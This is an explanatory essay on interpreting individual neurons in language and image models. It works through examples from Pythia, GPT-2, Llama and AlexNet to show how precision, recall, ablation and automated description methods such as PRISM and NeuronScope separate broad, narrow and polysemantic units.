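In the largest model, the probe for passive verbs, such as "killed" in "Kennedy was killed", found neuron 8,915 in layer 8 (L8.N8915). The neuron had high recall and low precision, so under the rule it was either polysemantic or broader than its label. Gurnee and colleagues then looked at the tokens and found that it fired on all the passive verbs, but also on neighbouring adpositions (in English, mostly prepositions such as "by") and on past participles in clauses that modify a noun, such as "eaten" in "paintings eaten by moths".

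The extra tokens on that list are all closely related to passive verbs, unlike dice or poetry, so the neuron is much better described as broad than as polysemantic.

Some of the apparent breadth may come from the label. Gurnee and colleagues took their grammatical labels from the English Web Treebank, a collection of web text that the Universal Dependencies project annotates. According to Universal Dependencies' *Voice*, the project used to mark a participle as passive only if it had an explicit passive auxiliary, such as "was" or "got". It now marks every past participle with a passive meaning, including "eaten" in "paintings eaten by moths". The project made this change in November 2023, with *Universal Dependencies 2.13* (Zeman and colleagues, 2023), after Gurnee and colleagues had run their probes, so some of the neuron's false positives would be true positives today.

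Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* lists 3,255 passive verbs among the treebank's 27,889 verbs, but only 1,643 passive auxiliaries, so the old rule would cover about half of today's passives. A neuron that fired on exactly those 3,255 verbs would detect passive meaning perfectly, but the old annotation rule would make it look too broad. Its recall would be 1, but its precision would be only about 0.5 across all the verbs in the treebank. Its precision would be about 0.8 if 20% of the test examples were positive, as in Gurnee and colleagues' grammatical datasets.

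The prepositions are harder to explain. A preposition is not a kind of verb, so a wider concept that covers both would have to be something like "part of a passive construction". Alternatively, the neuron could still be reacting to the verb "eaten" when the model reaches "by", because attention layers carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

The prepositions may not have affected the neuron's scores. For labels that apply to only one class of word, such as verb tense, Gurnee and colleagues drew their negative examples only from that class. If they did the same for passive voice, every negative example was a verb, so firing on "by" could not have counted as a false positive. The low precision would then have come entirely from the neuron firing on other verbs, and a researcher who looked only at the probe's errors would have missed the prepositions.

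### The verb neuron

The probe for verbs in general found L9.N7566 in the same model, which has the opposite pattern of high precision and low recall. This neuron fires on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive verbs, verbs used as adjectives ("a ruined sandwich"), past participles in certain other grammatical roles, or plural verbs that form the main predicate of a sentence.

"Narrow" fairly describes the neuron's scores, but nobody has a simple name for the concept it detects, if it detects a single one. Many of these misses are consistent with a neat sub-concept of verbs, much as French nouns are a sub-concept of French. Passives and adjectival participles are among the least verb-like verbs, so a label such as "verb in the active voice" would probably raise the neuron's recall a good deal. But the neuron also misses plural main verbs, and "bark" is as active in "dogs bark"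 as it is in "to bark". Gurnee and colleagues warn against assuming that a model will divide up language in ways that are convenient or familiar to people.

The class weights are unlikely to have caused the verb neuron's low recall, because balanced weights favour recall here. They may, however, have contributed to the passive-verb neuron's false positives.

L9.N7566 is silent on passive verbs, but L8.N8915 fires on them, so the network may represent "verb" as a union of several narrower features. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a union is easy to confuse with superposition, because in both cases a probe on one neuron does badly and a probe on several does well. To tell them apart, they suggest checking which neurons fire together. In a union of separate categories, usually only one of the neurons fires on a given input, whereas in superposition several polysemantic neurons fire together.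 Their probes could not combine L8.N8915 with L9.N7566, because they trained each probe on a single layer.

Narrow neurons may also become more common as models grow, through a process Gurnee and colleagues call neuron splitting. In their illustration, a small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet. The label "all capitals" would fit the small model's neuron well but be too broad for each of the larger model's neurons.

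### Athletes, sports and Canada

For labels about people, Gurnee and colleagues looked up names in Wikidata, a public database, and found passages that mention them in The Pile, the collection of text used to train Pythia. They probed only the activations on surnames and used each name at most three times so that no famous person would dominate the results. One dataset covered players of American football, association football, baseball, basketball and ice hockey. Using the probes, they found neurons that responded to the names of players of one sport.

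Every example in this dataset, positive or negative, was an athlete's surname, so a neuron for basketball players and a neuron for basketball in general could get the same scores. To see what else the neurons responded to, Gurnee and colleagues computed each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest averages included players' names but also other tokens related to the sport, so these neurons are broader than their labels.

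The same basketball neuron could also look too narrow if the label were "athlete". On a test set of the names of athletes, actors and politicians, it might have high precision, but it would miss the footballers. So the neuron matches "basketball player" on a list of athletes sorted by sport, but it is too broad for that label in ordinary text and too narrow for "athlete".

The hockey neuron was an exception, since the tokens that activated it most strongly suggested that it was about Canada. "Canadian" and "ice hockey player" overlap, but neither contains the other. The overlap is probably much larger in this dataset than in the world, because Canadians are common in professional hockey and rare in the other four sports. Adding Swedish hockey players and Canadian singers to the test set would separate the two concepts. If the neuron is about Canada, it should fire on the singers but not the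 Swedes.

Averaging by token shows which words activate a neuron but mixes together the contexts in which each word appears. A neuron that responds to "puck" only in stories about Montreal would therefore look the same as one that responds weakly to "puck" everywhere.

### French, French nouns and things French

The label "is a verb" applies to single tokens, but "is in French" usually describes a whole passage. To find neurons for particular languages, Gurnee and colleagues used passages of up to 512 tokens from the proceedings of the European Parliament, in nine languages. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained the probe to predict the language from that average.

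The average does not reveal which tokens produced it. Suppose that a fifth of the tokens in French text are nouns, and compare two invented neurons that are both silent in other languages:

| | Fires on all French tokens | Fires only on French nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on French nouns | 1 | 5 |
| Activation on other French tokens | 1 | 0 |
| Average over a French passage | 1 | about 1 |
| Recall, counting passages | 1 | 1 |
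| Recall, counting tokens | 1 | 0.2 |

The share of nouns varies somewhat between passages, but rarely enough to matter over 512 tokens. With a cut-off of 0.5, both neurons classify nearly every passage correctly. Using each passage's maximum activation instead of its average would not help, because a single noun would make the passage count as French.

Averaging can also hide false positives. If a neuron has an activation of 1 on two tokens of a French name in a 512-token English passage, its average activation is about 0.004. The probe would correctly classify the passage as not French, and its scores would not reflect the two firings.

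After the probe had found a neuron, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the neuron's activation on every token separately. A neuron that responded only to nouns would have been inactive on most French tokens, but the one they found was active on French tokens in general. They also compared activations on the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages use the word "return", for example, but one neuron in the one-billion-parameter model fires on it only in code written in Go.

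*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports many language-specific neurons spread throughout a model, and suggests that some may have a job narrower than that label, such as producing words of one part of speech in one language. An automatic description of one neuron mentions Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes in religious or formal contexts.

Recording every token also revealed exceptions. The French neuron fires on French names and other tokens strongly connected to France, even when the surrounding text is in another language. These are false positives for "is in French". The neuron may be a language detector that treats a French name as evidence of French, or it may detect a wider concept that includes both the language and the country. Many of the code neurons instead stop firing inside comments. The comment tokens count as misses if the label covers the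 whole file, but comments are mostly ordinary prose, so the label should arguably exclude them.

Later work suggests that a language and the culture around it are at least partly separable. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, studied four models and six languages, though not French. They measured how often each neuron had a positive activation in each language, and selected the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in particular languages. They then did the same with texts chosen to represent six cultures. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were not specific to the associated language. This figure depends on the 1% cut-off, since a culture neuron that narrowly missed the language list would still count as purely cultural. The result is still a reason to test "French" and "about France" as separate labels.

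Two doubts about the French neuron remain. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained on the parliamentary passages could pick up on something other than language, because the passages are similar in style and topic. They also say it is extremely hard to prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. A random sample would miss a sufficiently rare second concept, so they recommend checking what activates the neuron most strongly in kinds of text where French should be scarce.

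### What ablation adds to the error counts

Precision and recall measure how well a neuron's activity matches a label, but not whether the rest of the network uses that activity. Researchers can test this by ablating the neuron, which means overwriting its activation, and measuring how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues set their context neurons to zero on every token. Removing one neuron raised the prediction loss on French passages by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss in other contexts barely changed.

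Removing the French neuron did not worsen predictions in other languages, which is useful evidence about its false positives. If the neuron were also important for predicting German or Greek text, those predictions should have become worse. The evidence is weaker for rare cases, because a few French names contribute little to the average loss over a long English passage. A more direct test would be to ablate the neuron only at those names and check whether the following words become harder to predict. Ablation reveals much less about misses, because setting an inactive neuron to zero changes almost nothing.

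The small effect in the larger model does not mean that its neuron is less specific to French. That model has about 43 times as many neurons, and the effect was 40 times smaller. The close match may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if the larger model spread the same computation over more neurons.

A follow-up study shows that a neuron can detect German well even if the model makes little use of it. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) searched for German neurons in copies of the 70-million-parameter model saved at different stages of training. They probed individual tokens, half German and half English, and found 229 neurons that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point. When the researchers ablated each neuron by fixing it at its average activation on English text, most of the ablations had no noticeable effect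 on the loss. Many of the neurons were good German detectors only briefly, early in training.

By contrast, the neuron with the highest F1, L3N669, reached 0.9 by the 13th saved copy and later peaked at 0.97. Ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4% at the 20th copy, but by more than 10% at the 100th. The neuron was already a good detector when the network barely depended on it, so a researcher looking only at its errors would have missed most of the increase in that dependence.

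Quirke and colleagues also traced how the trained network uses this neuron. It directly raises the probability of common German tokens, and it allows neurons in later layers to complete common German phrases. These effects support the label "German" more strongly than the F1 score does, because the score was based on comparing German only with English. A neuron for "not English" or for Germanic languages other than English could have scored just as well.

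Other neurons matched their labels but failed the ablation test. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that tracked people's gender, their occupation and whether they were alive, but removing single neurons made very little difference when the model classified people by these properties. The network may have computed the answer earlier, with these neurons only responding to it, or other neurons may have compensated for the missing one. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for sparse autoencoder latents in the smallest Pythia model. More of these latents mark plural nouns than affect the verb's form when researchers alter them.

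A neuron that is mostly active in Python may also matter for Java, even if its activations alone make "Python" look like a good label. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off the neurons most specific to one programming language often hurts the model's performance on that language and barely affects the others. For some languages, though, the selected neurons had no such targeted effect, which suggests that several languages share them. In CodeLlama 7B, English was the only language whose selected neurons had a clear targeted effect.

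## A neuron that responds to many unrelated phrases

The passive-verb neuron fired on too many words, but the extra words were closely related to passive verbs. Neuron 111 in layer 1 of the smallest Pythia model (70M.L1.N111 in Gurnee and colleagues' notation) also fires on far more than any one label covers, and its inputs have nothing obvious in common. They include "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

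### Almost perfect detectors of two-word phrases

A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, although the phrase means something quite different from the two words separately. Earlier researchers had suggested that neurons in early layers combine such tokens into more useful units. Gurnee and colleagues looked for these neurons using 21 compound words, including "prime factors", "blood pressure", "credit card" and "living room". In the Pythia models, neurons in layer 0 depend only on the current token, so layer 1 is the first layer where a neuron can respond to a pair of tokens.

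The dataset for each phrase had 2,000 short passages that ended with the phrase, 4,000 that ended with its first word and a different second word, and 4,000 that ended with a different first word and its second word. For "social security", passages in the last two groups could end with "social media" or "national security". The probe used only the activations on the last token.

These negatives guard well against mistaking a neuron that responds to one word for a neuron that responds to the whole phrase. A neuron that fires on "security" after any word would have thousands of false positives, so a high score means that the neuron responds to the pair. The researchers found many single neurons that separated a phrase from its negatives almost perfectly.

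They then ran the neurons on 300 million tokens of much more varied text from The Pile, where 70M.L1.N111 fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Hardly any of these could have appeared among the probe's negatives, because every negative shared a word with the phrase the probe was trained to detect.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a neuron fires on 98% of a phrase's 2,000 occurrences in the probe's dataset and on 1% of the 8,000 negatives. That gives 1,960 true positives and 80 false positives, so precision is 0.96. Now take ten million tokens of ordinary text in which the phrase occurs 100 times, and where other phrases also make the neuron fire on one token in a thousand. The neuron fires correctly 98 times and incorrectly about 10,000 times, so precision falls to about 0.01 while recall stays at 0.98.

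The probe's scores are only weak evidence that the compound-word neurons are polysemantic. All of them had higher recall than precision, but so did the passive-verb neuron, and the balanced class weights could explain some of the gap. If the scores come from the probe's own test data, almost all the false positives were near misses such as "social media", and the unrelated phrases barely affected them. The stronger evidence of polysemanticity is how the neurons respond to the wider text.

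The strongest activations would have been misleading too. When the researchers ran 70M.L1.N111 on 10 billion tokens of training text, 16 of the 20 strongest were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who read only those 20 examples might have concluded that the neuron detected one German word.

### Three neurons that together pick out "social security"

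If a neuron fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", later layers cannot distinguish the two phrases from its activation alone. Gurnee and colleagues show how several such neurons together can resolve the ambiguity. They found three neurons in the same layer that fire on "social security" and mostly don't fire when only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on many other inputs, some more strongly than on "social security". But the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

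The sum works because the three neurons share one phrase but otherwise mostly respond to different ones. Suppose the shared phrase occurs 10 times in a million tokens and each neuron fires on it every time. Each neuron also fires on 1% of all other tokens, independently of the others.

| Neurons that must all fire | Firings on the phrase | Firings on other tokens | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 |
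| 2 | 10 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 |

In real neurons, however, one very strong response to another phrase could push the sum over the cut-off by itself, and two neurons may share more phrases than they would by chance.

Two-word phrases suit this kind of sharing especially well because only one of them can end at a given token. The network never has to represent "social security" and "prime factors" at the same position, so it doesn't have to distinguish one phrase from two when the total is intermediate. Concepts that can occur together interfere more often, but still rarely if both are rare. For example, two independent concepts that each appear on one token in a thousand coincide on one in a million.

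Gurnee and colleagues regard this as the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. However, neurons could also be polysemantic without superposition if the model represented features as mixtures of neurons. To address this possibility, they compared the 50 best neurons in a layer with the 50 best random mixtures of neurons. The single neurons predicted the phrases better, which suggests that individual neurons are meaningful. The researchers argue that there are more features than neurons because a model seems to recognise an enormous number of phrases, names and facts, which is persuasive but isn't a count of the features.

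They also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. Suppose a network stores n mutually exclusive features as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius α, and recovers them with a function that sets negative values to zero. For perfect recovery, the radius and the bias b (a constant added before that function) must satisfy

α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1

b = −α² cos(2π/n)

With five features, α² is about 1.4 and the bias is about −0.4. With ten, α² is about 5.2 and the bias is about −4.2. Packing in more features requires larger weights and more negative biases, and the Pythia models show this combination mainly in the first quarter of their layers. The researchers call this suggestive, since the calculation describes a simplified case and something else could produce the same weights.

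### Looking for a shared meaning

A researcher who reads a unit's false positives may miss what they have in common. It's better to propose a meaning and test it on new inputs.

The online explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* illustrates this with a neuron that responds to cats and cars. If the neuron detected sleekness, pictures of snakes and ferrets should activate it too. According to the explainer, researchers found in experiments like this that such neurons respond only to cats and cars. This is evidence against the sleekness explanation, but not against every shared meaning. Nick Cammarata's proposal that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape predicts responses to other V-shaped objects, so it must be tested separately.

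The test is therefore better at showing that a unit is broad than that it is polysemantic. A researcher can gather strong evidence that a unit is broad by correctly predicting its response to inputs that nobody has tried. The evidence that a unit is polysemantic is mostly that every proposed meaning has failed so far, which is convincing only if the researcher has tried good ones.

A neuron can also seem polysemantic because the researcher does not know the concept it represents. A commenter on the online post *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) imagines a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. A researcher who knew little thermodynamics would see the activation along this direction rise when the system warmed up and when two gases mixed, and might conclude that the direction was polysemantic.

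Chan gives a mathematical example of the same problem. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The network can approximate each square with a few neurons, some of which fire when x + y is large. If a researcher varies x and y separately, these neurons seem to respond to two unrelated quantities, although each detects only their sum. There are only two features, so superposition is not involved. Chan gives no example of this from a real model, and thinks that superposition probably causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity that researchers see. The example also seems a poor explanation for a neuron that responds to "prime factors" and "International Coven".

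### Clusters and the faceted neuron

Another approach is to group the inputs that activate a unit. Gurnee and colleagues suggest doing this by clustering the network's internal activations on those inputs. A single clear cluster is evidence that the unit has one meaning, and several suggest that it may have more.

Faceted neurons, which respond to several kinds of one thing, are difficult to classify by clustering their inputs. A cutlery neuron's inputs could form three clusters, for knives, forks and spoons, while the inputs of a neuron for dice and poetry would form two. By number of clusters, the cutlery neuron would look more polysemantic, even though it responds to a single concept. Clustering can show that a neuron's inputs fall into groups, but someone still has to decide whether the groups are part of one concept.

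Image networks contain real examples along this scale. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) studied neurons near the end of ResNet models, a family of image classifiers. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most strongly and cropped each to the part that mattered for its activation. They split the crops into two groups by visual similarity, as measured by another image model, and compared the average distance between the groups with the average distance within them. The comparison is necessary because the clustering method always returns two groups, even for a neuron with one meaning.

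Among the neurons with well-separated groups, one responded to lipstick and boars. Another responded to white spots, both on dark round objects and on birds' wings. The lipstick-and-boar neuron looks polysemantic, but the white-spot neuron is better described as faceted. A researcher who labeled the white-spot neuron "spotted wing" would count the round objects as false positives, much as one who labeled the other neuron "lipstick" would count the boars.

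The result also depends on what the researcher clusters. Dreyer and colleagues found that the layer's activations could separate images for irrelevant reasons. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the activations also reflected aeroplanes and boats elsewhere in the picture, so images could look further apart than they were from the neuron's point of view. The researchers' own method clusters the contributions that drive the neuron instead. For each neuron i in the layer below, the contribution to neuron k is

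contribution = Aᵢ × (∂Aₖ / ∂Aᵢ)

where A is a neuron's activation and the second factor is how quickly neuron k's activation changes with neuron i's. An aeroplane that has no effect on the vegetation neuron contributes nothing. Clusters based on these contributions matched visual similarity better than clusters based on activations.

### What a gain from extra units can show

Probes usually score higher when they can use more neurons, so an improvement is not enough to show that units are polysemantic, even when three neurons together detect "social security" much better than one does. Gurnee and colleagues report that F1, averaged over their models and labels, rose from 0.83 with one well-chosen neuron to 0.89 with eight. With randomly chosen neurons, it rose from 0.57 to 0.76. A gain shows only that the added neurons carry some information about the label that the first one lacks.

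Even a large gain has at least three possible explanations. The label may be a union of narrower concepts, as when separate neurons for different sports together cover "athlete". It may instead be a conjunction, which applies only when several conditions hold at once. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female footballer, whom a network could represent with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for footballers. Or the units may be polysemantic, like those for "social security".

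| | Union | Conjunction | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main errors of one unit | Misses | False positives | False positives |
| Units that fire on a positive case | Usually one | All of them | Several |
| What else each unit responds to | Little outside the label | One coherent wider concept | Unrelated things |

Checking which units fire together can identify a union, but it cannot distinguish a conjunction from superposition, because several units fire together in both. The neuron for women would fire on every living female footballer and on many other women, so it would have high recall and low precision. Adding the other two neurons would remove most of its false positives, as adding neurons does for "social security".

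Adding units to a probe does not reliably distinguish a broad unit from a polysemantic one, because combining units can also make a broad unit more useful. For example, a unit for all cutlery becomes a good knife detector if the probe can combine it with a unit for blades. The researcher still has to check what else each unit fires on. A unit that fires on women in general has a clear meaning, whereas firing on women, dice and tax law would suggest that the unit is polysemantic.

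The obvious way to detect "social security" would be to combine a neuron for "social" as the previous word with a neuron for "security" as the current one. The choice of negatives helps show that the three neurons are not simply detectors for the separate words, because they mostly did not activate when only one of the words was present.

Counting which units fire together also leaves out how strongly they fire. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that about 38% of the most active neurons in the language model Gemma-2-2B were the same for all four parts of speech tested. This overlap is weaker evidence of polysemanticity than it may seem, because a neuron that is active on nearly every word would also produce it.

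Fereidouni and colleagues therefore also compared the full range of each neuron's activations for different concepts, using a score that is 0 if the ranges coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. For four news topics, the model's neurons averaged 0.37. Some neurons were active for several topics but at clearly different levels. They suggest that such neurons may still count as monosemantic. Under the definition used here, these neurons would not count as monosemantic if the topics were unrelated, but later layers could use the levels to tell the topics apart. A probe with a single cut-off would miss these differences in level.

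### How PRISM describes a unit's inputs

Reading thousands of activating inputs takes a long time, so researchers have started to automate it. Earlier systems usually gave each unit one description, which suits a broad or narrow unit better than a polysemantic one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that writes several descriptions for each unit.

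PRISM runs the network on web text in passages of 512 tokens and averages the unit's activation over each passage. It samples 1,000 passages from the top 1% of these averages, spread evenly across that range so that the strongest do not dominate. A second model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard algorithm sorts the embeddings into five clusters. A language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro in the main experiments) then reads the 20 strongest passages in each cluster, with the most active tokens marked, and writes a short description of what they share.

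The method then calculates two kinds of score. The polysemanticity score is the average similarity between the embeddings of the five descriptions, so a lower score means a more polysemantic unit, despite the name. The second kind of score tests a single description. A language model writes 10 new texts that contain the described concept, and the researchers compare the unit's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score is an AUROC, the probability that a text written from the description activates the unit more strongly than a random text does. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

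One GPT-2 XL neuron examined with PRISM was on an OpenAI list of possibly monosemantic neurons. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns.

Kopf and colleagues tested about 60 units in each of four models. The table gives the average AUROC for PRISM's best description of each unit, for all five of its descriptions, and for the best competing method that produces a single description.

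| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Best single-description method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope SAE latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.62 |

The first column overstates PRISM's advantage, because the best of five descriptions will usually outscore a single one even if all of them are poor. In an earlier version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belonged to other neurons, and the best of five still scored 0.65, slightly above the 0.64 of the single-description method. Descriptions of randomly grouped sentences reached 0.68. PRISM's 0.85 is still substantially higher than these figures, which are the fair comparison. For the other three sets of units, the results give much less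 reason to trust the descriptions.

PRISM would probably struggle with a neuron like 70M.L1.N111. Averaging over 512 tokens almost erases a response to a single phrase, as it does with a French name in an English passage, so PRISM may never sample the passage. Five clusters are also too few to represent dozens of unrelated phrases. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed number of clusters may miss important concepts. They found that using more clusters improved the best description of each unit but made the average description worse.

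The clusters could also reflect the wrong thing, as with the aeroplanes in the vegetation pictures. PRISM embeds whole passages, so a neuron that fires only on the word "knife" could have separate clusters for recipes, crime reports and shop listings. The language model could use the marked tokens to identify knives as the common element, but it might not.

### How NeuronScope splits a description

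*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters descriptions instead of the inputs. GPT-4o reads text that strongly activates a neuron and writes a broad explanation that includes every plausible pattern. It then splits the explanation into separate statements, each with one condition, such as "this neuron activates when the '#' symbol appears in comments". An algorithm groups statements with similar embeddings and picks the most central statement from each group.

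The last step improves each statement by trial and error. GPT-4o writes eight new versions per round, for up to five rounds. A different language model uses each version to predict the neuron's activations on held-out text, and the step keeps the version whose predictions correlate most strongly with the real activations.

The researchers applied this to four layers in each of three models. Neurons averaged between 4.5 and 5.5 groups in Llama-3.1-8B and between 2.2 and 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The final correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, about 0.05 to 0.10 higher than before the rewriting step.

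These numbers support the rewriting step, but they provide little evidence about whether splitting the explanation improves it. The main comparison is between NeuronScope and a version without rewriting, and both split the explanation in the same way. Liu and colleagues show side-by-side examples from a rival method that writes one description, but they give no scores for it. They also chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. These neurons seem especially likely to be broad or polysemantic, so the averages may not apply to other neurons.

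A neuron's group count can also exceed its number of unrelated meanings. For one Llama neuron, the single-description method gave the names of particular American cities, including Corvallis, Pullman, Rolla and Orono, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope gave three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. These describe one concept at three levels of detail. Another neuron's three descriptions covered fields, keywords and function names, all in computer code, so that neuron looks more faceted than polysemantic.

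### Whether automatic judgements of "unrelated" are reliable

Both methods compare embeddings of written descriptions instead of having a language model directly judge whether two groups of inputs are related, so a unit can look polysemantic because its descriptions are bad. This may have happened with Llama 3.1 8B. The earlier version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports that the five descriptions of a Llama neuron were often hardly more alike than five descriptions taken at random from other neurons. It suggests that Llama's neurons respond to more diverse concepts. But the average description of these neurons scored an AUROC of only 0.52, so many of the descriptions may have been wrong.

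A unit's five descriptions can also agree with one another and still be wrong about the unit. Of the four sets, the Gemma Scope latents had the most similar descriptions, which suggests that each latent has one meaning. But their average AUROC was 0.43, so texts written from the descriptions tended to activate the latents less than random texts did. The similarity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the descriptions also pass a test against the unit's activations.

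Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM's scores with human judgement. Seven people labelled the clusters for eight units and rated how well the labels fitted together, from 0 for completely diverse to 1 for fully consistent. For one polysemantic neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and PRISM's score was 0.38, and the researchers describe the overall agreement as strong. But eight units is a small sample. The participants also worked from clusters that PRISM had made, so their ratings could not show whether PRISM had sampled the wrong passages or grouped them by an irrelevant topic.

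Embeddings are likely to capture relationships that are obvious from the words, such as the one between knives and forks. They are less likely to capture that cats and cars share a V shape, or that warming a gas and mixing two gases both raise entropy. The descriptions would then seem unrelated even if each were accurate.

For now, several descriptions of a unit are best treated as guesses about what activates it, and a researcher can test whether one wider concept explains them all. The Llama neuron for town names would be a good candidate. If it detects university towns, it should fire on the names of university towns outside the original examples, but not on the names of similar towns without a university. If it fires on both, "town" is the better label, and if it fires on neither, it may respond only to a particular list of names.

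## Vision and text neurons that score well while most activations are false positives

A label can fit nearly all of a neuron's strongest activations but very few of its weaker ones. Anyone who read only the top examples of the neuron for "prime factors" and "International Coven" would have thought it detected one German word. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in image classifiers, where earlier researchers had reported units that detect lamps, buses and other objects.

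Most of their data come from AlexNet, a 2012 network now mainly of historical interest. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, such as "Monarch butterfly" and "school bus". Each unit in its last layer stands for one class, but nobody assigns meanings to the units in the hidden layers before it. The researchers recorded the activations of about 5,200 units in the last three hidden layers on the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly, 1,241 of which showed Monarchs.

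### Four ways to score a butterfly unit

Researchers led by Bolei Zhou had proposed a simple test in 2015. They looked at the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of them showed the same thing. Gale and colleagues compared a version of this test with several other measures, including these:

- **Top-activation precision** is the largest share of the most active images that belongs to a single class.
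- **Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS)** is (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the unit's average activation on the class and μ₂ is its average on all other images.
- **Recall at perfect precision** is the share of the class's images that activate the unit more strongly than every image from any other class.
- **Maximum informedness** is the highest value of recall + specificity − 1 over all classes and cut-offs. Specificity is the share of images outside the class on which the unit is silent.

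Unit 255 in layer fc7 scores very well on the first two measures. Monarchs made up 97 of the 100 images that activated it most. Its CCMAS was 0.9, so its average activation on Monarchs was 19 times its average on other images. But its recall at perfect precision was only 0.08, because at least one non-Monarch image activated it more strongly than 92% of the Monarchs did. No hidden unit the researchers tested had a higher recall at perfect precision.

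Recall at perfect precision is a severe measure, since the highest-scoring image of something else sets the cut-off. With 720,000 such images, one mislabelled photograph near the top could ruin the score. The recall of 0.08 means that a cut-off high enough to exclude every false positive also excludes most Monarchs, though the unit may still respond to them.

Informedness is much less sensitive to false positives. Unit 3290, which also responds to Monarchs, had the highest informedness of any unit, 0.91. Yet Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images that activated it above its best cut-off were not Monarchs. This share was at least 96% for every unit they tested.

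They call this share the "false alarm rate", but they formally define that term as the false positives divided by all the images outside the class, which is the false positive rate F from the base-rate formula. Since specificity is 1 − F, informedness is recall minus F, so an informedness of 0.91 means that F is at most 0.09. The reported 99% must instead be the false positives divided by all the images above the cut-off, which is 1 − precision.

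Even then, 99% seems slightly too high. If the unit fired on all 1,241 Monarchs and 9% of the other images, about 98% of its firings would be false positives, and a lower recall would reduce that share. The difference hardly matters for the argument, but readers who mistake the 99% for a false positive rate will badly misunderstand the unit.

The unit can have an informedness of 0.91 despite such poor precision because Monarchs are so rare. For example, with a recall of 0.95 and a false-positive rate (F) of 0.04, it would fire on about 1,180 Monarchs and 28,800 other images, giving a precision of 0.04.

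### One unit at several cut-offs

Gale and colleagues give the most detail about unit 1199 in layer fc6. Their figures allow us to work out its scores at three cut-offs:

| Images that count as firings | Monarchs | Other images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 most active | 59 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| The 100 most active | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| All with an activation above zero | 1,169 | over 120,000 | 0.01 | 0.94 |

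The unit looks narrow at the two higher cut-offs, as if it detected some particular kind of Monarch, and broad or polysemantic at the lowest. The narrow appearance comes from the test, because 60 firings can cover at most 5% of 1,241 Monarchs, however good the unit is.

At some cut-off in between, the unit fires on exactly 1,241 images, the number of Monarchs. Precision and recall are then equal, as they would be for any unit and label when these counts match, even if the unit responded only to lamps. Their equality therefore doesn't show that the unit is neither too broad nor too narrow. How high the two scores are at that cut-off matters more, but the study does not report them for this unit.

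The unit's activation was exactly zero on 72 of the Monarchs, about 6% of them, and on more than four fifths of all the images. No cut-off can recover those 72 Monarchs without counting the unit as firing on every image.

The many zeros also help explain the unit's high CCMAS of 0.92. When most other images contribute nothing to μ₂, even moderate activations on one class produce a large ratio. In an extreme case the researchers constructed, a unit that responds to only one image has a perfect CCMAS of 1.

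### What the false positives could be

Gale and colleagues conclude that networks like AlexNet do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, but they admit that this partly depends on what "detector" means. One standard they consider reasonable is that at some cut-off, hits should outnumber both misses and false alarms, which means recall and precision are both above 0.5.

The conclusion is persuasive for labels as specific as "Monarch butterfly", but a perfect detector of a broader category would also produce a large share of false positives. ImageNet divides dogs into more than 100 breeds, so if a unit fired on every dog and nothing else, about 99% of its firings would be false positives for the label "flat-coated retriever".

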